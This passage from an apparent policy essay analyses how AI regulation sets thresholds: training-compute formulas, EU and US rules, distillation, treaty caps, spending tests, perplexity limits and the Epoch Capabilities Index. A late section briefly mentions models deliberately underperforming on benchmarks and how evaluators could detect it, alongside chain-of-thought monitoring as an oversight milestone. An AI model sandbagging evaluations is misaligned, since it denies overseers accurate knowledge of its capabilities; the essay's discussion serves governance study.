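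This defence is stronger for the 2024 changes than for those of 2026. In 2024 Anthropic explained why the old autonomy threshold had been too low. But in February 2026 it removed a research threshold just after admitting that it could barely tell whether a model had crossed it. If a threshold is hard to measure, that is at least as good a reason to improve the test, or to act as if the model had crossed the threshold, as it is to choose a higher one.

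The European code requires signatories to log how and why they change their frameworks. The log would be more useful if companies also applied the old and new wording to their latest model and published both results. Outsiders could then see whether a revision had corrected a definition or moved that model into a lower tier.

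## Training compute as a threshold

Companies decide where their own tiers begin, and they can revise the wording when a model comes close to the next one. Legislators wanted a test that was the same for every developer and could be applied before a model existed, so the European Union and several American states use training compute.

### Estimating the compute

A language model learns by predicting the next token in its training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) to make the prediction: a multiplication and an addition. It needs about four more per parameter to work out how to correct the model afterwards. The total is therefore roughly

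C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is almost four times the European threshold of 10^25 but well below the American states' threshold of 10^26. Some newer models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so N counts only the parameters in use for those models.

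A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware. Suppose it runs 16,000 chips for 69 days, each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, and the training software achieves 40% of that speed. The total is again about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission, recommends that developers report both estimates, because a large gap between them would suggest a mistake or a false declaration.

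Neither estimate is exact. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the EU accepts an error of up to 30%. That margin makes no difference for Llama 3.1, but a developer that reported 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25 and crossed the threshold.

### The European presumption

The EU has two compute thresholds. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as "general-purpose" if training it took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This is roughly the compute needed to train a model with one billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens. The figure is only indicative. For example, a chess program trained with 10^24 FLOP does not count, because it can do only one thing.

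The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. Its provider (usually the developer) must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. Large training runs take a lot of planning, so the Commission expects providers to estimate the compute before the main run begins.

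A provider can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the European Commission. Under the Commission's *Article 52*, it must show that its model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the compute threshold. It can submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished. The most direct argument is that the model is weaker than the most advanced models of the day. Because those models keep improving, the provider of a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP might have had no case in 2024 but a good one in 2026. The Commission will not accept the argument that filters or other safeguards make a highly capable model safe enough to leave the category. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers its arguments.

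The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold. The criteria, in Annex XIII of the Act, include

- the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, and the compute,
- the kinds of input and output the model handles,
- its benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools,
- and its reach, which the annex presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU can use it.

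The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Officials can therefore correct the compute threshold's errors in both directions, but each correction takes staff time and evidence about what the model can do.

### The American thresholds

The 10^26 FLOP threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump rescinded in January 2025. No model on the market had reached the threshold when the order was issued. According to Maldonado in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, xAI's Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025. State legislators had by then copied the threshold, although the order itself was no longer in force.

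| Measure | Compute threshold | Money test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, US | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Rescinded in January 2025 |
| SB 1047, California | 10^26 FLOP | Compute for training worth more than $100 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | 10^26 operations | $500 million in annual revenue, for the strictest duties | In force since January 2026 |
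| RAISE Act, New York, as amended | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | Enacted |

The revenue test separates rich developers from poor ones that have trained equally large models. In California, a start-up that rents enough chips to pass 10^26 operations still has some duties, but only a large developer has to publish a full safety framework. New York's law originally set a $100 million minimum for compute costs and covered models distilled from larger ones. Maldonado reports that the March 2026 amendments replaced both provisions with California's language.

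Unlike the EU's presumption, the American thresholds conclusively determine whether a model is a frontier model. A developer in California cannot have its model excluded by showing that it is mediocre, and under the state's definition officials cannot add a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Early, countable and expensive

Much of the case for compute concerns timing. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, concedes that basing rules on capabilities would be more direct. But governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it, when somebody may already have stolen it. By contrast, Erben and colleagues think a developer typically knows one to three weeks before the main training run starts that the run will cross a compute threshold.

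Compute is useful as an early warning only if it is related to capability. Researchers have measured "scaling laws," under which a model's errors in predicting text fall predictably as its developer uses more compute and data. Training compute rose 10,000-fold between GPT-2 in 2019 (about 2 × 10^21 FLOP) and GPT-4 in 2023 (2 × 10^25 FLOP), according to Belfield. The scaling laws predict average errors much better than they predict when a model will be able to help with a particular task, such as growing a virus.

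Large training runs are also hard to hide. They need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and a developer that rents the chips leaves records with a cloud company. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each nuclear item under international export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. An inspector could therefore check a developer's declaration against chip sales and power use without seeing the model.

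A compute threshold exempts small developers because reaching it is expensive. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs nearly $140 million, and a run of 10^25 costs about $14 million. A university group that spends $50,000 would be far below either threshold and could tell that without legal advice. By contrast, a rule that covered every model "able to help with a biological weapon" might oblige the same group to run tests it could not afford.

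Belfield states that his argument assumes compute will continue to drive progress. He would find the scheme much less attractive if scaling stopped working or developers found significantly better algorithms.

### Capability without a large training run

The first serious challenge to that assumption came in September 2024, the month he wrote, when OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that o1 did better on many tasks when it had more time to think, and that this extra computation happens when the model is used. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding but was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

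Running a model takes very little compute compared with training it. Generating or reading a token takes about two operations per parameter. AISI allowed each model 100 million tokens per attempt in its simulated network attacks, which for a model of Llama's size comes to about 8 × 10^19 FLOP, or two millionths of its training compute. A thousand such attempts would use about 0.2%. A user can therefore get considerably more out of a model without noticeably increasing the kind of compute total used in the law.

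The newest model also doesn't always use the most training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures, concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier, although GPT-5 was the better model. OpenAI had used a smaller model and put more of its effort into the later stages of training. OpenAI has published neither total, so this is an estimate, and Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute again. Ranking models by compute can therefore be temporarily wrong about the most capable models, for which an accurate ranking matters most to the law.

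Developers can also transfer ability from a large model to a small one by distillation, in which the small "student" model learns from text the large "teacher" model writes. Suppose Llama 3.1's largest version writes a trillion tokens to train a student with 8 billion parameters. The student's training compute depends on what the law counts.

| What the law counts | Total for the student |
|---|---|
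| Training the student only | 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Training the student and writing the text | 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Both of these and training the teacher | 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP |

The first method puts the student below both European thresholds, the second puts it between them, and the third puts it above both. The European Commission's *Recital 111* includes the generation of synthetic data in the total, which rules out the first method if the developer generates the text to train the student. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) criticises industry recommendations that leave out the teacher's training, and calls this omission the "distillation loophole". Counting the teacher's training, however, would give a weak student a total that is a poor measure of what it can do.

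Ball and Ramakrishnan list further questions that a law would have to settle. A training run may fail halfway and restart from an earlier version, repeating some of the work. A model might continue to learn after release, so that every use adds to its training. Or a model above the threshold might produce a more efficient design for a new model below it. Each question has several reasonable answers, so two states could count the same model's compute differently. A developer also has reason to choose whichever method keeps its model just under the threshold, as navies did with 10,000-ton cruisers.

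Specialised biological models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and they need much less compute than general models. The 2023 order gave them a separate threshold, a thousand times lower than the general one. ESM3, a protein-design model from 2024, took about 10^24 FLOP to train, which is ten times the biological threshold but a hundredth of the general one. The state laws have no separate threshold for biological models. In the EU, a model that only designs proteins would presumably fall outside the rules for general-purpose models, for the same reason as the chess program.

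Two models that seem harmless separately can also be dangerous together. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer whose best model is a skilled autonomous agent that was never trained on the most sensitive biological data. The developer also has a much weaker model that was trained on that data. If the agent could query the weaker model, it might be more dangerous than either model alone, and adding up their training compute would not reveal this.

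### How quickly a fixed figure ages

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same performance with less compute each year. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r every year, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take

10^25 / r^t

after t years.

| Yearly improvement | Compute needed after two years | Time until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Time until 10^22 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
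| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 25 months | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 15 months | 3.9 years |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10^22 FLOP | 10 months | 2.5 years |

After two years, the results from the slowest and fastest of these rates differ by a factor of 28. A threshold of 10^25 would miss the capability in every case, but a regulator who wanted to lower it would not know by how much.

The true rate is uncertain. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in predicting text halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Their 95% interval ran from five to fourteen months, or a factor of 5.3 to 1.8 a year. A rate of 6 is just outside that range and 16 is far outside it, but the study did not cover improvements in the later stages of training or in the tools a finished model can use. The rate may also differ between writing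 code and giving laboratory advice. Distillation makes the rate harder to measure, because a company that catches up by copying a rival's answers may appear to have invented a more efficient method. Erben and colleagues say the experiments needed to separate these causes are prohibitively expensive.

The largest training runs keep growing, even as reaching a given capability takes less compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that they grew four to five times a year between 2018 and 2024. As chips improve, more companies can also afford to exceed any fixed threshold. Maldonado cites Epoch AI's projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, but objects that most of them will pose nothing like a catastrophic risk. A fixed threshold can therefore miss dangerous models trained with less compute while covering many models that don't pose such a risk.

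Whether to raise or lower the threshold therefore depends on its purpose. If officials want to examine the few most advanced models, they should raise it as training runs grow. If they want to cover every model with a particular dangerous capability, they should lower it as algorithms improve. Suppose the largest run uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the threshold is kept at a tenth of the largest run, initially 5 × 10^25. If the largest runs grow 4.5-fold each year, the threshold would rise to about 10^27 in two years. If algorithms improved threefold each year, a capability that once took 5 × 10^25 FLOP would by then take 5.6 × 10^24, about 180 times less than the new threshold. The United States raised its limits on computer exports in the same way, which left weapons designers with machines as useful as the ones it had once restricted.

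### A first filter that officials revise

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that compute is meant to serve only as the first filter that Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend, not to measure danger. A filter can make some mistakes if they do little harm. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer has to do some testing and paperwork, and officials can release it from further duties. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is a worse mistake, because it might go untested. The EU's power to designate models reduces that risk, but only if someone tells officials about the model.

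Erben and colleagues choose the first of the two purposes and would use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They would raise the European threshold to 10^26 and review it twice a year. The EU AI Act already requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". But the version in force on 27 July 2026, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*, still gives 10^25, almost two years after the Act took effect. SB 53 requires an annual reassessment.

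An expert panel would also need a reason to pick one number over another. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest calibrating the threshold with a broad set of capability tests. For example, if a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP matched one that had needed 10^25, the panel could halve the threshold. They would not use the tests as the threshold itself, because people can only test for dangers they have thought of. They also want a substantial safety margin until such tests become more precise. Even so, the panel would lower the threshold only after a more efficient model existed, so the first such model could fall below the old threshold.

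### Caps in proposed treaties

A compute threshold can also set the largest training run that anyone may carry out. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) finds that proposals for treaties generally advocate lower thresholds than those in legislation. A lower threshold makes sense for a ban meant to prevent a catastrophe, because one missed model may be enough to cause it, whereas a reporting law that misses a model can still cover later ones.

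The lowest cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superintelligence (AI far better than people at all mental tasks) likely to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training above 10^24 FLOP, requiring approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and leaving smaller runs unrestricted. Several models that anyone can already download exceed the cap, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, but people could still use existing models. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training would be dangerous, and give that as a reason to start low.

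They also admit that better algorithms would weaken the cap. If training efficiency tripled every year, a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1 could be trained within the cap after about 15 months. Their treaty would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training, using interviews and whistleblowers for enforcement. Compute was appealing largely because inspectors could count chips without asking what researchers were thinking about, and a low cap that has to last for decades loses some of that advantage.

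*Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes a less restrictive version, with a cap of 10^27 FLOP and registration of American runs above 10^25. It would count the teacher's training in a distilled model's total and limit computation during use to 10^20 operations a second. That limit equals the useful output of about 250,000 of the chips in the cost example above, so it would restrict huge deployments but not a criminal who runs a model overnight on a few dozen chips.

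The height of a cap also determines whether anyone could enforce it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. At the speed assumed in the cost example, reaching each total would take the following times.

| Chips in the data centre | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
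|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |

A hidden site with 1,000 chips could thus exceed the lowest cap in a month, but would take eight years to reach 10^26. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would allow no more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. Tracking new chips from the factory would make this limit easier to enforce, because only a handful of companies make them. Chips already sold are harder to track. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to an owner but had located the buildings that house only 15%. That survey looked for large sites in public sources, so intelligence agencies could find more. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect that, as the cap is lowered, the search for hidden chips will fail before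 other parts of enforcement.

### Regulating the developer instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would use a company's spending, rather than a property of its models, to decide whether it is covered. In their illustrative statute, a company becomes a "covered frontier developer" if it spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Its duties would then extend to all its risky activities. A company with one covered model and a company with fifty small ones would be treated the same if they spent the same amount, and nobody would have to decide how to count a failed training run.

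Some dangers come more from companies than from models. A developer might let a rival state steal a secret training method, fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems, or connect two models it should have kept apart. A rule about large models would not cover these cases. American regulators already regulate banks at the company level, with duties that depend on a bank's size, because financial products change faster than the firms that sell them.

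Ball and Ramakrishnan also oppose using dangerous capabilities as the trigger for a law. If a developer's duties began only when it found such a capability, it would have a reason not to look. Williams and Freund reported a similar worry inside Anthropic about admitting that a model had crossed a threshold. A spending test removes that incentive because a company has the same duties whatever its evaluations show. The law can still require capability tests, and an alarming result would lead to stronger safeguards without affecting whether the law applies.

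A spending threshold is still a numerical proxy, and $1 billion has no better scientific basis than 10^26 FLOP. Companies could dispute which salaries and chips count as frontier research. Inflation and rising AI budgets would also push more firms over the threshold, though probably more slowly than with a compute threshold. More seriously, the statute would not cover a small company that does something dangerous. A firm that spent $30 million a year could distil a leading model, train it on sensitive biological data and release it. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not want their approach to be the only form of regulation, and they leave open a trigger that a company could meet in either of two ways.

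Whether a law requires both a compute test and a spending test, or only one of them, matters as much as the figures. A 2026 blueprint for federal rules by ARI, an American advocacy group, would cover a developer only if it had trained or begun to train a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and had spent at least $100 million in the past year. This would exempt both a rich company with small models and a poor company with a large one. Requiring only one of the tests would cover those two companies, but still not the $30 million firm with its distilled model. To cover that firm, a law would need a power like the EU's to designate a model based on its capabilities.

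## Thresholds on measured general ability

A regulator could also limit how capable a model is overall, regardless of how much compute or money went into it. Such a limit would cover the $30 million firm's distilled model if it was capable enough. To set the limit, regulators would need a single number for general ability that every company calculates the same way. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

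### Calculating perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To score it, a tester takes a text that the model never saw in training and notes the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n.

Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gave the first a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.2. The negative logarithms are about 0.69 and 1.61. Their average, the log-perplexity, is 1.15, and the perplexity is e^1.15, or about 3.2. A model that spread its probability equally over about three tokens at each step would have roughly the same perplexity. A model that gave every token in the text a probability of 1 would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

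### The scores OpenAI published

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the proposal in the essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published with scores for its models since GPT-3.5. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) dates it to 22 November.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
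| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model, not named | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Solving open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown |

The perplexities in the table assume natural logarithms, which are usual in machine learning. With base 2, log-perplexities of 0.99 and 0.76 would mean perplexities of 1.99 and 1.69.

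These differences are averages per token, so even small ones add up over a passage. Over 100 tokens, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 means the newer model gives the actual text about 3.3 million times the probability that the older one did.

The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki chose it because OpenAI relies most on these scores when judging its own progress.

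### Pachocki's argument

According to Pachocki, developers first pretrain a model on a huge collection of text, then use prompts and further training to draw out its latent abilities. On this view, surprising new abilities come mainly from pretraining.

He argues that perplexity has tracked those abilities for years. GPT-2 set a record for predicting text and was arguably the first model to write coherent paragraphs consistently. GPT-3 predicted text better still and could learn a task from a few examples. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before the model at 0.76 began producing what he calls groundbreaking results. Benchmarks, by contrast, become useless within a few years, because early models fail every question on a hard test and later models answer every question on an easy one correctly.

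Pachocki admits that it was not clear in advance that these abilities would appear at these scores. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development whom thezvi quotes, says that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which scores. Pachocki also does not know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and he warns that developers may not be testing for it.

He treats this uncertainty as a reason for a general limit. A company can define a tier only for a danger it has thought of, whereas a limit on overall ability could also stop a model with a dangerous skill nobody foresaw. But the same uncertainty makes the number hard to choose, because the danger might begin at 0.74 or not until 0.60.

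He argues for acting soon because he thinks AI could bring a sudden run of discoveries in pretraining research, like the one in mathematics, perhaps as early as 2027. His reason is that researchers have often overlooked simple ideas for years. He expects AI to help with safety research too, but not fast enough to keep up. He offers only modest evidence that such a run of discoveries has started. He attributes most of the steep improvement in OpenAI's scores in 2026 to long-term investments in research and computing, though he says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

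Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within it until they can monitor models better. One milestone he suggests is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having a person or another AI system read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. PYMNTS notes that he set no value for the first limit and no date.

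Unlike a compute threshold, a perplexity limit would account for better training methods. If a company found a way to train a better model with the same compute, the model's perplexity would fall. Tenobrus, a METR employee speaking in a personal capacity and quoted by thezvi, prefers perplexity to compute alone for this reason. Developers can also plan around a perplexity limit more easily than around a test of one skill, because log-perplexity is the average error that scaling laws predict. They can forecast the score before a training run, watch it fall during the run and stop at the limit.

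### Comparing different companies' models

Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses of perplexity. One is that companies train on different data and use different test texts, so their scores are hard to compare. They also use different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens.

Suppose two models assign the same probability to a 100-byte line of code, and its negative logarithm is 20. If one company's tokenizer divides the line into 25 tokens, its model scores 20 / 25 = 0.80. If the other's divides it into 20, its model scores 1.00. The second model looks worse although it predicted the line equally well. A company that wanted to stay on the permitted side of a limit would therefore have a reason to use longer tokens. Measuring by the byte removes the difference, because both models need

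20 / (100 × ln 2) ≈ 0.29 bits per byte.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested this measure when he published a score for the company's MAI-2 Base model. The model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison was possible because OpenAI had given Microsoft access to its test text and the two companies use the same tokenizer. Suleyman called the access a special case. Even OpenAI's series may not be fully consistent, because the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and, according to thezvi, may not have corrected for it.

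The choice of test text can also mislead. Pachocki concedes that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on. A new model trained mainly on biology papers might likewise predict OpenAI's code badly and stay well within the limit, yet still give dangerous advice about pathogens. Testers could add scientific papers and ordinary prose to the test, but developers would then have to agree how much each should count.

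Outsiders also cannot check a score on private code. OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured the scores produced the shape of the curve, which thezvi doubts but considers possible. If OpenAI published the test text, others could repeat the measurement, but the text might end up in training data and inflate later scores. An independent evaluator with a secret text would avoid both problems, but would need access to models that companies have not released.

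Evaluators are only beginning to get that access. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised it, but thezvi writes that neither has fully provided it, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets. Inspectors have no easy substitute. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

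Anthropic has been slower than Microsoft to publish comparable scores. It listed its shares on 19 November, and thezvi thinks American securities law may make it hard to publish them before a quiet period ends on 14 December.

### Abilities that perplexity misses

Pachocki also lists as a weakness that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers object that a low score does not show that a model's answers are accurate. A model could improve its average score by getting better at predicting routine parts of a program, such as closing brackets, without getting any better at breaking into computers. A regulator could use the score to decide when to test a model closely, but would still need the other tests to decide which safeguards the model needs.

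Perplexity also leaves out improvements made after pretraining. Pachocki cites chain-of-thought reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do but does not improve its score. On OpenAI's chart, thezvi finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models.

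Someone planning a cyberattack can use only the abilities that people know how to draw out of a model. Those grew enormously, even if, as Pachocki could reply, GPT-4 already had the abilities in latent form and OpenAI later learned to draw them out. A perplexity limit adopted in 2023 would have treated the two models almost alike.

The scores have improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so perplexity may be a better guide to progress now than it was in those three years. Even so, the breakthrough at 0.76 is weak evidence that better prediction caused the mathematical results. As thezvi points out, almost everything about AI models improves over time, so a new ability will usually coincide with a better score. OpenAI could test whether better prediction was the cause by giving the same later training to base models with different scores and seeing which solve the problems.

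### An unknown floor

Pachocki's remaining concern is that nobody knows the lowest log-perplexity a model could reach. Even a perfect model couldn't predict some text, such as a programmer's arbitrary name for a file. The minimum is therefore above 0, but it might be 0.3 or 0.6.

The location of the floor affects how much progress a given limit allows. If the floor is 0.50, a model that improves from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 23% of its avoidable error, because its distance from the floor falls from 0.26 to 0.20. If the floor is 0.65, the same improvement removes 55%, because the distance falls from 0.11 to 0.05. Pachocki expects small gains near the floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence. If so, evenly spaced limits would allow more progress at each step, just as models became harder to control.

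### The proposals of 30 November

Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made the idea company policy, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). In the statement OpenAI published, they call for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes "relative to people". These limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would focus on whether people can monitor the model.

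Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and would use it alongside other evaluations. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because an IQ score measures a person relative to other people, but one cannot tell from a log-perplexity of 0.70 whether a model is slightly or vastly more intelligent than a person. Someone would have to establish how perplexity relates to human intelligence before it could be used to enforce the limit they describe. They give no value for that limit, and they accept that applying any shared standard will take some judgement.

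*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines five principles for American legislation. The fifth would allow the government to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has not named a metric for these thresholds, so a developer cannot tell how close its next model is to one. thezvi criticises Anthropic for preferring capability evaluations to perplexity without offering a specific alternative.

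In June, Anthropic suggested how a law could begin before a metric of general ability exists. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's framework would first cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Officials would review these criteria every year and eventually replace the compute threshold with one based on capability.

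Amodei's fourth principle also depends on a measure of ability. A company that develops a model with "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day version, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Someone would have to decide how much better a model must be for the wait to apply. Otherwise, a company could make many small improvements and never trigger it.

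Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Their criterion is closer to what people fear than any perplexity score, but a company would need to know whether it could control a model before building it.

### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project, an American group that forecasts AI development, thinks governments should limit the computing power used for AI research instead. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) supports giving the government power to block dangerous models, but expects judgements about which models are dangerous to be contested because the science of risk assessment is immature.

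In August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* described a limit on research computing. Companies might have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. A company with a million chips could use only 50,000 to make its models more capable. Auditors inside the company could check how it used its chips without deciding how dangerous a model was, and the same percentages would apply to every company.

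The group also noted that most of the extra time gained from fixed percentages comes while models are still relatively weak, when a delay is worth less. In August it thought a direct limit on risk would be ideal if competent assessors enforced it, but worried that companies would pressure the assessors and that a hostile government could abuse the system.

Lifland also estimates how much Amodei's measures would slow progress. In the group's model, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's 14-day version would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept it up. Anthropic has also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, but Lifland estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. These are medians from a very uncertain forecast, but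 they show why the AI Futures Project worries about limits that apply only to pretraining, the stage that perplexity measures.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids perplexity's largest omission because it measures finished models. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks to place both models and tests on one scale. In simplified form, the expected score of a model with ability C on a test of difficulty D is

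S = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a sets how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. Suppose a test has a difficulty of 140 and a is 0.1. A model with an ability of 150 would be expected to score 73%, and one with an ability of 160 would score 88%. Epoch AI works backwards from many such scores to estimate C. Two models need not have taken exactly the same tests, provided enough tests overlap, so the index can compare models released years apart.

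The index becomes less precise when the best models answer almost everything correctly. On the test in the example, raising the score from 50% to 51% adds 0.4 points to the estimated ability, but raising it from 98% to 99% adds 7. A single wrongly marked answer could then move a model across a threshold. Epoch AI has to keep adding harder tests, which would be unnecessary with a perplexity test.

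The AI Futures Project suggested using the index, or a version focused on skills such as automating AI research, to check whether its compute limits were working. It wanted some of the benchmarks kept private, because companies might otherwise train for them or make their models deliberately underperform. Evaluators could check for deliberate underperformance by training the model further on the tested tasks and seeing whether its scores jumped.

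A general index can also miss a specialised model, such as one that is excellent at virology and mediocre at everything else. Even if everyone agreed how to calculate the index, a regulator would still need a separate test for virology.

### Limits relative to the best model

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier system as one whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. This definition needs no fixed score, because the threshold rises as the best models improve. It suits their purpose of directing audits at the most advanced developers, but regulators would still need a common measure of performance to decide how far behind a model is.

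A relative threshold works less well for identifying dangerous models. A dangerous model could leave the category after a year merely because rivals had released better ones, as with the American limits on computer exports. A relative threshold also cannot stop the best models from improving, since they are at the frontier however capable they become.

Under one of the AI Futures Project's August proposals, companies could use AI for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. If the best models gained one point a month on some index of ability, the newest models allowed for research would be nine points behind. If progress accelerated to four points a month, the gap would grow to 36 points. The restriction would therefore tighten automatically as progress sped up, without anyone having to measure ability.

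The group considered a cap based on the Epoch index for the same purpose but thought it more complicated, since a date is easier to check than a score. Under the nine-month rule, auditors would still have to decide which work counts as AI research and how to treat old models that a company had just retrained. The rule would also only delay the use of a model, so even a model too dangerous for the work would eventually become available.

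## Whether the categories can do without quantities

Even a rule based on a number or a date needs words to say what it applies to. Drafters who start with words meet the opposite difficulty, because sooner or later somebody asks how much of a dangerous ability is too much. The argument that they must answer with a number has four steps:

- A tier works only if different people would sort the same systems into it.
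- The features that make an AI system dangerous, such as skill and reliability, come in degrees.
- People can sort degrees alike only if they agree on a line.
- An agreed line is a number.

If every step is true, a tier written in words either conceals a number or does not work.

### Standards that a judge or panel applies

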